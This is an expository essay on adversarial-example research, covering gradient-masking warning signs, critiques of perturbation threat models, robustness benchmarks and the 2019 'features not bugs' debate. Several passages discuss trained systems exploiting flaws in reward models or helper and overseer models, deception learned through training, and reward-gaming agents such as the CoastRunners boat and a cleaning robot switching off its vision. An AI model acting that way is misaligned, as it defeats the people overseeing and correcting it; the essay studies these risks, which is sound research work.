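An attacker with more power can always copy a weaker one. If a classifier looks stronger against the stronger attacker, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues turned this reasoning into five warning signs:

- A one-step attack causes more errors than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
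- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images, although it could simply swap in a picture of something else.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger ε does not produce more errors.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. Images made to fool a different network cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own attack, which had full access to the encoded network, only cut it to 80%. The last sign can be checked against a hard limit. At an ε of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture plain gray, so no classifier can beat guessing.

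Carlini described an extreme case in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defense published at a top computer security conference had 92% accuracy on ordinary images and close to 100% when its inventors attacked it. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction made the classifier better, following it in the other direction should make it worse. He changed one character in the code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

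Researchers still make this mistake even though the signs are known. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found masked gradients in another defense and noted that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of the problem. Passing such tests is also weak evidence that a defense works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a long checklist for evaluating defenses and warned that a completely useless defense could satisfy every item.

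### Three motives for attacking a classifier

The 2019 checklist, written by nine researchers including Carlini, Athalye and Goodfellow, opened with reasons to study defenses. One is to stop a real attacker, such as a spammer or an advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker. But the group conceded that few people stand to profit from making self-driving cars misread signs, and that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, as other researchers had complained the year before.

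Another motive is to measure worst-case behavior even when no attacker is expected. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If a strong directed search for failures finds none, that is good evidence that unforeseen randomness will not cause one either.

The last motive is scientific. Machines match or beat people's ordinary accuracy on some tasks, but small changes that people barely notice can make a machine no more accurate than guessing. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress toward human ability that test scores don't.

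A researcher's motive affects the threat model. Someone protecting a particular spam filter can assume that the attacker never sees its weights, but someone looking for the worst case for a car's vision system has no reason to withhold information from the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues nonetheless argued that all three motives call for an "infinitely thorough" adversary, one who spends as long as it takes to find the best attack. They also wanted every paper to state a threat model, even if it wasn't about security, because otherwise no experiment could contradict the paper's claims.

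The second motive is close to the view of Yudkowsky's fictional security expert, Coral, who told Amber that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Mainstream researchers had reached that position because their measurements had repeatedly failed, and it didn't commit them to any view about hostile machines.

### Whether chance can do what an adversary cannot

In his talk, Carlini applied worst-case reasoning to alignment. He argued that if an adversary who is trying to make something happen cannot succeed, randomness will not make it happen either. By this reasoning, the worry about a model "just happening to discover how to deceive the user" would not come true if people who tried to cause that behavior could not.

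Robustness to an adversary implies robustness to random inputs only if those inputs come from the set the adversary may choose from. If no input in that set causes a failure, no random draw from it can. Fog or a tilted camera changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so even a perfect score against perturbations within that limit would not guarantee correct results under those conditions.

The premise is also hard to establish, because an experiment can show that a particular attack failed but not that every attack would. The fourth warning sign, random guessing that finds errors a gradient attack missed, is a direct counterexample to the careless version of the argument. In that case, the attack missed the errors because the adversary was incompetent. The inventors of the thirteen defenses in 2020 had nearly all tried adaptive attacks, and could have been falsely reassured in the same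 way when those attacks failed.

Training searches for behavior that earns a high score, so a model can learn to deceive its users without stumbling on deception by chance. People who try and fail to make a model deceive them have, at best, ruled out deception that arises by chance. To rule out deception learned through training, they would need a search at least as thorough as the training was. The argument is therefore weakest when the trained system is itself the adversary, which is the case that matters most to people who hold the security view of alignment.

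A classifier that fails against attackers won't necessarily fail in ordinary use. Random pixel changes would almost never produce the pattern that fools a linear classifier, so a classifier that every attacker can fool might run for years without making that kind of mistake by accident.

Carlini advised avoiding any alignment problem that includes the adversarial example problem, since researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. He also thought alignment was harder to test. A correct label is easy to define, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He said he could judge an image defense in two days and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

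### Harder fixed tests

Other researchers kept the fixed test set and made it harder. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's ImageNet-C corrupts the standard ImageNet test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. WILDS, a later collection, uses changes that occur in practice. For example, a model trained to spot tumors on slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. Both measure average-case error under distribution shift, which Amodei and colleagues had described as a difference between the training distribution p₀ and the test distribution p*.

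Adversarial attacks and corruption tests can be used together. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised anyone claiming general robustness to try common corruptions, random rotations and plain noise that they had not used in training. These tests need no gradient, so a defense cannot pass them by masking its gradients. They also cover changes too large for an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel.

A fixed test misses rare failures, which a directed search can find if they lie within the permitted changes and the attack works properly. A fixed test also covers only the shifts that someone thought to collect, and developers who know the test can tune their models to it. So a good score on foggy photographs is evidence about how a model handles fog, and perhaps similar weather, but little evidence about what an opponent could do.

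### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of defenses designed to make benchmark results more reliable. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and limits the kinds of defense it accepts so that these attacks give a fair estimate of robustness. Its organizers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which "cannot be standardized by definition", and record the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each model.

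Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled its scores. The best CIFAR-10 model labels 75.28% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The average over 98 models from 2018 to 2024 is 53.44%. On ImageNet, where the limit is half as large, 30 models average 46.69%. The best result that survived attack in 2018 was 47% on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same limit, so the top score has risen by about 28 points. Robustness still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The leading model labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

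The leading model uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations in its internal signals around their average. This flattens the network's response, much as thermometer encoding did. AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, which offers some protection against a false score, but an adaptive attack would be most informative on this sort of design.

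Larger models and more data will probably not make classifiers as robust as people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. The best classifier reached 74% accuracy under attack, and the curves level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

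In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original label. The usual definition of error under small perturbations assumes that the correct label never changes. If their estimate is right, the realistic ceiling is around 90%, and the leading model is 15 points below that rather than 25 points below 100%.

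In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described robustness to small perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day", and they kept that judgment in *Position*, the version published at a 2026 conference. They considered language models harder in every respect. Researchers cannot agree on what counts as a harmful answer, attackers can type anything, and companies change their models without notice, which prevents others from repeating experiments.

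Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blamed the slow progress on researchers' pursuit of benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. They noted that later work showed most defenses without proofs to be flawed, often using attacks that already existed when the defenses were published. They feared the same would happen with language models, where one way of detecting faulty tests no longer works. An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed, so if it fails, the test is faulty. With language models, unlimited automated attacks often failed even against models with no special defense, while skilled people could still talk the models into misbehaving. A failed attack could therefore mean that the model was robust or that the attack was weak.

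Some researchers are more optimistic about language models. Rando and colleagues reported the view that these may be simpler to protect in principle, because a language model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, whereas an image classifier must still be able to give every label in the right context. They themselves proposed that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security hole or to advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they recommended small, formally defined problems, like the limits on pixel changes that the field had studied for a decade.

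## The 2018 critique that attack models were unrealistic

For several years researchers had argued about whether a defense could withstand small changes to an image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) asked why an attacker would keep the changes small. Four of its five authors worked at Google Brain, including Goodfellow, who had helped start the research it criticized. Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defenses and concluded that most of this work studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

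"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" criticized only papers that claimed to improve security. It exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, and did not object to studying small perturbations to learn how neural networks work.

### Five kinds of attacker

In almost all of the papers, the attacker receives a random image from the test data, may change it by no more than ε, and wins if the classifier then makes a mistake. To find out who might face these rules in practice, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by their action space, the set of inputs they can choose from.

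| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | No real case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that fools both the face recognition cameras and the guards |
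| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | A spammer composes an image from scratch to deliver an advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service whose attackers needed to make an undetectable change to an input, and found none. Subtlety often helps, because it makes an attack easier to deny and slower to discover. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will put up with odd cropping.

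The limit ε is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values by far more than the usual limit. Two altered images can be equally far from the original by such a measure even when one looks almost identical to it and the other badly damaged.

Other researchers had suggested ways attackers could use subtle changes to images. A driver might alter a license plate slightly so that a traffic camera misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a person can review the photograph, so the driver would do better with a clear spray that overexposes the plate and defeats human reviewers too. A forger might alter a check so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would reverse it, so traditional forgery might pay better.

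### The stop sign

Papers on defenses most often mentioned self-driving cars. In the usual scenario, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign, and a car fails to recognize it and drives into the intersection. The best-known demonstration used plainly visible stickers, so it already broke the rule that changes must be small.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the attack with other ways to cause a crash. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and considerable effort. The sign may not fool the model in the actual car, and it has to work despite changes in lighting, viewing angle and image size. An attacker could instead put a bag over a real sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and, by their reckoning, works every time. Signs already get knocked over, and the paper includes a photograph of a fallen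 one.

The designers of a self-driving car need a control system that stays safe when sign detection fails for any reason. Signs blow over in the wind, some intersections are missing signs, pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and classifiers misread some ordinary signs. A classifier that resisted tiny changes but misread more ordinary signs might make the car less safe.

Human drivers also notice a fallen sign, and someone will put it back up. An attacker who wanted only machines to fail, for as long as possible, would therefore have a reason to put a sticker on the sign instead. Gilmer and colleagues allowed for advantages of this kind, but they did not accept the defense papers' assumption that such an attacker had to be subtle.

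### Attacks without a perturbation

Under the standard rules, an attacker can sometimes succeed by submitting the random image unchanged, because the classifier may get it wrong anyway. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it, since none had a test error of zero. They listed eleven papers whose defenses increased the error on ordinary images, which made those models more vulnerable to this attack than a model with no defense.

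The same trade-off exists today. By Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, someone submitting random photographs would need about 200, on average, to find one that the best ordinary classifier gets wrong, but only about 16 for the leading robust classifier.

People with no apparent training in machine learning were already fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. They posted their successes on Twitter, including photographs of a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog essay on the critique, advised engineers to prepare first for "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

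Gilmer and colleagues then tested a leading defense, an adversarially trained network for MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), against an attack it was not designed to resist. Many people had tried to break the network with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change the background in any way, except for pixels within a distance of two from a bright part of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

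A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no access to the network or its training data, and it found an error in a median of six tries. Raising ε would not solve the problem, because a limit large enough to allow these backgrounds would also allow an attacker to turn one digit into another. The experiment tested one defense on one simple dataset, but that defense was the best available, and a real attacker might make changes like these.

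A perfect test score would not guarantee safety either. Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) had studied this earlier in the year in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their synthetic dataset consisted of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on. Since the correct answer is known for every point, nobody can dispute what counts as an error.

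A neural network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million others. But a gradient search that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Geometry explains why such rare errors can be so near. The best average distance to an error that any classifier can achieve on the inner sphere is about

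Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the share of the sphere that it gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 in 100, the distance is at most about 0.10. To double it, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000. The networks in the experiment came close to this limit, so on this dataset the only way to make them much more robust was to make them more accurate.

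Gilmer, Adams and colleagues cited the spheres paper as showing that an adversary can reliably find errors even when the test error is below 10⁻⁸. A sample of 20 million points cannot establish a rate that low. The evidence comes from a simpler network whose boundary has an exact formula, so the researchers could calculate its error rate. The paper gives estimates of 10⁻¹¹ in one place and 10⁻²⁰ in another. The rate was this low even though most of the 500 numbers that define the boundary were outside the correct range, because their effects canceled out at a typical point.

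In another run, the researchers started this simpler network from a perfect solution and continued to train it to reduce its average loss. The average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors again. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same kind of network learned a boundary with no errors, so the errors were not inevitable. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues also cautioned that nobody had proved a similar limit for photographs.

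### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what the test set attack implies, and they gave his view its own section. The others held that a classifier that makes more errors on the inputs an attacker may choose should be easier to attack. Their summary included the rule "Degrading test error should be assumed to make a system less secure."

Goodfellow answered that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. For security, it matters whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered image for each original. These images have zero volume in the input space, but an undefended model gets most of them wrong. This is a sound objection to volume as a measure of security, but an attacker without access to gradients can still submit ordinary images until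 the model gets one wrong.

He proposed choosing a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. Let C be the accuracy that a defense costs on ordinary inputs and R the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defense pays for itself when attacks make up more than this share of the inputs:

C / (C + R)

The critique took its example from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018), which proposed training a network to give similar raw outputs for an image and its attacked version. This defense would be preferable to an undefended model only if attacks were expected at least 7.1% of the time. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. Given that gain, a break-even point of 7.1% implies that the defense lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about 2 percentage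 points. Kannan and colleagues too had described limits on pixel changes as a simplified task and expected realistic attackers to do something else.

The gain may not have been real. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released version of the defense that July. The defense's inventors had used at most 10 steps of gradient search on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The inventors accepted this result but said the numbers in their paper came from other, unreleased models. If those models were equally weak, R is about zero and the defense would not be justified however often attacks occurred. Goodfellow's method is still valid, but it depends on R, which researchers had repeatedly overestimated.

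The result is similar with more reliable numbers. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.9 points less accurate than the ordinary one on ordinary images and gets 75.28% right under attack. If the ordinary classifier always fails under attack, the break-even share is 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or 7.3%. If a mistake under attack also does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls below 0.1%, because the 75.28 is multiplied by 100.

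In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris made a closely related calculation for companies. They assumed that an ordinary model with accuracy A fails under every attack, while a robust model does as well under attack as on ordinary inputs. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, a company can give up at most p × A in accuracy on ordinary inputs before the robust model does worse overall. With a 95% accurate ordinary model and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. This is Goodfellow's formula for the case of a perfect defense. Robust training can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, which makes it even harder to justify.

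### Evidence from deployed systems

Gilmer and colleagues had based their scenarios on judgment and called them sketches. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) added evidence from companies, including Meta. They thought that the 2018 critique focused too much on computer vision and that it described a time when fewer companies used machine learning.

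A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defense. The first checks whether a program is acting in place of a person, the second whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and the third whether it behaves like a normal user. Only the last layer, the classifier that most research attacks, examines the content. Spammers who fail do not learn which layer stopped them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also criticized research for concentrating on vision models in isolation.

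Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A security firm's detector had examined hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had used simple tricks that didn't require a gradient, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the image (20).

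This sample probably understates the skill of the best attackers, because it contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A fully successful attack would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not prove how any particular page was made, and conceded that real attackers might compute gradients after all.

A 2021 contest showed how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. Teams had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Researchers often measure effort by the number of queries to the model, and the winning team used the fewest, 320, but its two members took 42 days. One person needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Someone attacking a real company might well prefer the second method.

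Research had moved only partway toward realistic attack conditions. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% tested on images and 20% experimented on real systems.

Two of the researchers behind the stop sign stickers later joined the critics. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with others, argues that reviewers hold attacks to a much lower standard than defenses. It examines a 2023 attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. In the version that assumes partial knowledge, a doctor or nurse must know of roughly 24,700 of the week's 82,498 requests for records. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

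Eykholt and colleagues criticized the habit of testing every defense against an attacker with unlimited access to the model, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done much to establish. In a hospital, such access would be a serious breach, and ordinary monitoring might catch the attacker's queries long before an attack worked. Taking these safeguards into account is sensible when protecting a hospital but misleading when measuring a model's worst-case error, because monitoring can stop an attacker's search without removing the model's errors.

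Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported cases and found that most had cheaper remedies than a robust model. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. The office could have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys. Cylance's antivirus product was an exception. Outsiders extracted a list of trusted files from the product and copied text from it into malware, which the product then failed to block. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, so hiding the model was no defense, and Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable answers.

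The critics relied on their own judgment to rate which attacks are realistic, and they made an exception for governments and banks, whose enemies have more money and patience. They also wanted researchers to develop benchmark threat models closer to real use, and to keep these separate from "lab" threat models, which are used to find out what machine learning models can and cannot do.

### Research problems and threats

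Catherine Olsson, then a researcher at Google Brain, had drawn a similar distinction in a March 2019 post, *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. Small perturbations can matter as an unsolved research problem because nobody knows how to build a classifier that handles them, whether or not anyone would attack that way. Calling them a real-world threat requires a further claim about attackers and their options. Olsson thought that machine learning experts usually knew the difference but that journalists and policy people often missed it. Carlini made the same distinction in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* when he discussed a picture of a cat that a classifier mistakes for guacamole. "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole," he told his audience, but he thought the example pointed to something fundamental about all machine learning models.

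A simplified research problem can be justified without a realistic attacker if there is some reason to expect that solving it will help with harder problems. Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped for this in 2014 when they proposed the limit on pixel changes. By 2018 the best defenses were trained directly for that limit and did not carry over to other attacks, as the digits with altered backgrounds showed. In a footnote to the critique, Goodfellow still defended the work as basic research that might help security later.

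*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a post on an AI safety forum, offered a less flattering explanation, that the topic was popular because one short equation defines the problem and researchers can work on it without knowing anything about any particular application.

Olsson saw the same confusion in agent foundations, the theoretical work on alignment associated with MIRI. Researchers there also simplify a problem to understand it and then have trouble explaining why the simplified version matters.

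### Whether the critique reaches misaligned AI

Gilmer and colleagues wanted anyone who studies a set of rules in the name of security to give at least one convincing example from a real system. They accepted that researchers should think about future threats, but preferred those with some basis in the present. Yudkowsky's argument did not meet this standard in 2018. Its supporters could cite agents that exploited the scoring of video games, such as the boat in CoastRunners, but no deployed system that had searched for flaws in its overseers and done serious harm. By Olsson's criteria, misaligned AI was then an unsolved research problem, and presenting it as an existing threat would have repeated the mistake of the stop sign papers.

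The objection is somewhat weaker when the adversary is the trained system, because it depends on the motives of human attackers and the effort an attack takes. A thief needs a reason to attack and will look for the easiest way. An agent in training already has a reason, since it gets more reward if it finds a flaw in the reward function, and its developer provides the computing power for the search. Facebook tries to stop programs from making repeated attempts, but DeepMind researchers gave their agents a million steps in each of their gridworlds. The comparison with human attackers is more useful after deployment, when access limits, audits and human review can hinder a misbehaving model much as they hinder a spammer.

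In another respect, the critique strengthens the security argument, because Gilmer and colleagues complained that the imaginary attacker had too few options. An agent that exploits a learned reward can steer toward any situation within its reach, so it is closer to the thief with the stolen phone than to the attacker in the defense papers. Gilmer and colleagues themselves described adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. The spheres also provided a measured case of what Coral, the security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogues, had only assumed, that a directed search can find failures too rare for millions of random tests to reveal.

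*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies this critique to alignment proposals. Most of these proposals use helper models to train or check a more powerful system, which may gain by exploiting the helpers' errors. If so, a helper that withstands only small perturbations offers little protection. This argument addresses how much a misaligned system could exploit its helpers, but not whether training will produce such a system.

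An agent trained to get a high score does not need to fool the model that judges it with a strange input if there is an easier way. The cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined could switch off its own vision. A perfectly robust judge would not prevent this, just as a perfect sign classifier cannot read a stop sign that is lying on the ground. The critique therefore implies that defenses against small perturbations are less valuable as alignment work, but it also supports the broader worry about optimization.

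In September 2018 Goodfellow, Olsson, Carlini, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and others proposed a research problem that did not limit attackers to small changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any image. The model may decline to answer when it is unsure, but it has to label at least 80% of ordinary images in a test set correctly. It loses if it makes a single confident mistake, and the first model to go 90 days without one wins a large prize.

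Brown and colleagues argued that a model that never makes confident mistakes would be safer from accidents as well as attacks, so their rules combine the outside attacker and the imagined tester. The rules do not extend to a system that deceives the people who check it, because a model's answer counts as a mistake only if the human judges all agree on what the image shows.

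## The 2019 dispute over what adversarial examples show

In February 2017, more than a year before Gilmer and colleagues asked who would ever attack a classifier with tiny changes, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* gave a reason to study such attacks that did not depend on there being attackers. Goodfellow, Papernot and four colleagues wrote there that adversarial examples "give us some traction on AI safety". Safety research usually brought to mind very hard problems, such as ensuring that agents far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples showed that simple existing algorithms could already behave in ways nobody intended. Game-playing agents were vulnerable as well as classifiers, and a tiny change to the screen could make an agent move its Pong paddle down when it should go up.

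Some researchers regarded adversarial examples as a small, early case of misalignment, while others regarded them as a defect that better classifiers would fix. In 2019 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published an experiment directly relevant to this disagreement, and several researchers challenged the group's interpretation of the results.

### From misread images to misread rewards

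Goodfellow had linked adversarial examples to alignment in a December 2017 workshop talk, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. He described alignment as learning and respecting human preferences. By that definition, object recognition is a small alignment task, because the labels record people's preferences about how to categorize images. Someone who alters an image to maximize the probability of "airplane" is maximizing a model's estimate of one such preference. An agent that maximizes a learned reward puts the reward model under the same optimization pressure, as Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016. Goodfellow concluded that guaranteeing safety through alignment probably requires solving adversarial robustness first.

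The DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna reported on the talk. In *Deep Safety*, Krakovna (2018) pointed out that some proposals have the agent act cautiously when it is unsure what people want, but that an adversarial example can make a model extremely confident in a wrong answer, so the caution might never take effect.

Goodfellow's slides presented thermometer encoding, a defense, as one of two recent advances. Athalye and colleagues broke it within months, which supported Goodfellow's claim that the components of an aligned system were not yet robust.

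Goodfellow later argued in *A Research Agenda* (2019) that even the standard robustness score was too generous. The score assumes a random starting image, which leaves out the attacker he had described in 2018, who finds one mistake and repeats it. Against a classifier with a 2% error rate, such an attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake, so 10,000 submissions would produce about 99.5% errors. Goodfellow thought any fixed model would be a "sitting duck" and recommended models that keep changing after deployment. The agents in DeepMind's boat race behaved similarly to this attacker when they found one tile that gave too much reward and kept returning to it.

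### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that classifiers are easy to fool because they have learned real patterns in the data that people do not notice. Many earlier explanations had treated the errors as accidents of high-dimensional geometry or limited training data.

They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, the main definitions are

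Useful: E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

Robustly useful: E[ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true, on average, after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a tail or an ear has no advantage over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

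A made-up example shows how the more informative of two features can also be the more fragile. Suppose each object has two independent measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first measurement gets 84% of objects right, and one that uses only the second gets 98%. The best classifier uses both and gets almost 99% right.

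An attacker who can move each object by a total distance of 0.2 barely affects the first measurement but can change the second from +0.1 to −0.1. The combined classifier's accuracy then falls to about 9%, while a classifier that ignores the second measurement still gets 79% right. Under the definitions, the attack reduces the first feature's usefulness from 0.71 to 0.57 and the second's from 0.89 to −0.89.

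Ilyas and colleagues proved general results for data of this kind, which form two bell-shaped clusters. They traced the vulnerability to a "misalignment" between two measures of distance, one chosen by people to limit the attacker and one determined by how the data vary. Robust training blends the two measures and can reduce accuracy, as in the made-up case. But they also described data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists and ordinary training fails to find it.

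### The altered training sets

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set in several ways. They limited the size of each attack, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's 3,072 values. An attack of size 0.5, spread evenly over those values, changes each one by about 2 of the 256 brightness levels.

To make the *robust set*, the researchers first trained a network adversarially and treated the signals in its last internal layer as the features it used. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until that layer responded almost as it did to the original, and gave the result the original's label. Patterns left over from the unrelated image had no connection with that label, so mainly the robust network's features remained useful for predicting it. They made a *non-robust set* in the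 same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new classifiers on each set, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original test images.

| How the classifier learned | Ordinary images | Attack distance 0.25 | Attack distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
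| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinary classifier much more robust, so the vulnerability cannot come entirely from the network's design or the training algorithm. Many robustness scores of the period were false, so Ilyas and colleagues used up to 2,500 gradient steps to attack a classifier trained on a robust set. Its accuracy leveled off at about 48%, still far below the score for adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) later found that such robust sets still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap.

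The *relabeled sets* gave the more surprising result. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each image, changed the image by at most 0.5 to make an ordinary classifier assign it to that class, and made the wrong class its official label. To a person, the images look like mislabeled photographs, yet new classifiers trained only on them could label ordinary photographs correctly. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, their accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong classes were random and 43.7% when the wrong class was always the next one on the list. On a part of ImageNet with nine kinds of animal, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

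For example, a photograph of a dog now has the label "cat" and a faint pattern, added by the attack, that raises the first classifier's score for "cat". If that pattern were a quirk of the first classifier, photographs of real cats would not contain it, and learning to connect it with cats would not help a second classifier recognize them. The second classifier does recognize real cats, so at least part of the pattern must occur in photographs of them.

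The visible shape of a dog doesn't help the classifier learn to recognize real dogs. When the wrong labels are random, dogs appear under every label about equally often, so a dog's shape predicts almost nothing about its label. When the wrong label is always the next class in order, every dog is labeled "frog", and a classifier that relied only on visible shapes would label real dogs as frogs and have an accuracy close to zero.

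Shared patterns would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabeled images. Attacks built for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019, *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, published other researchers' comments on the experiment. The MIT team answered each one in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

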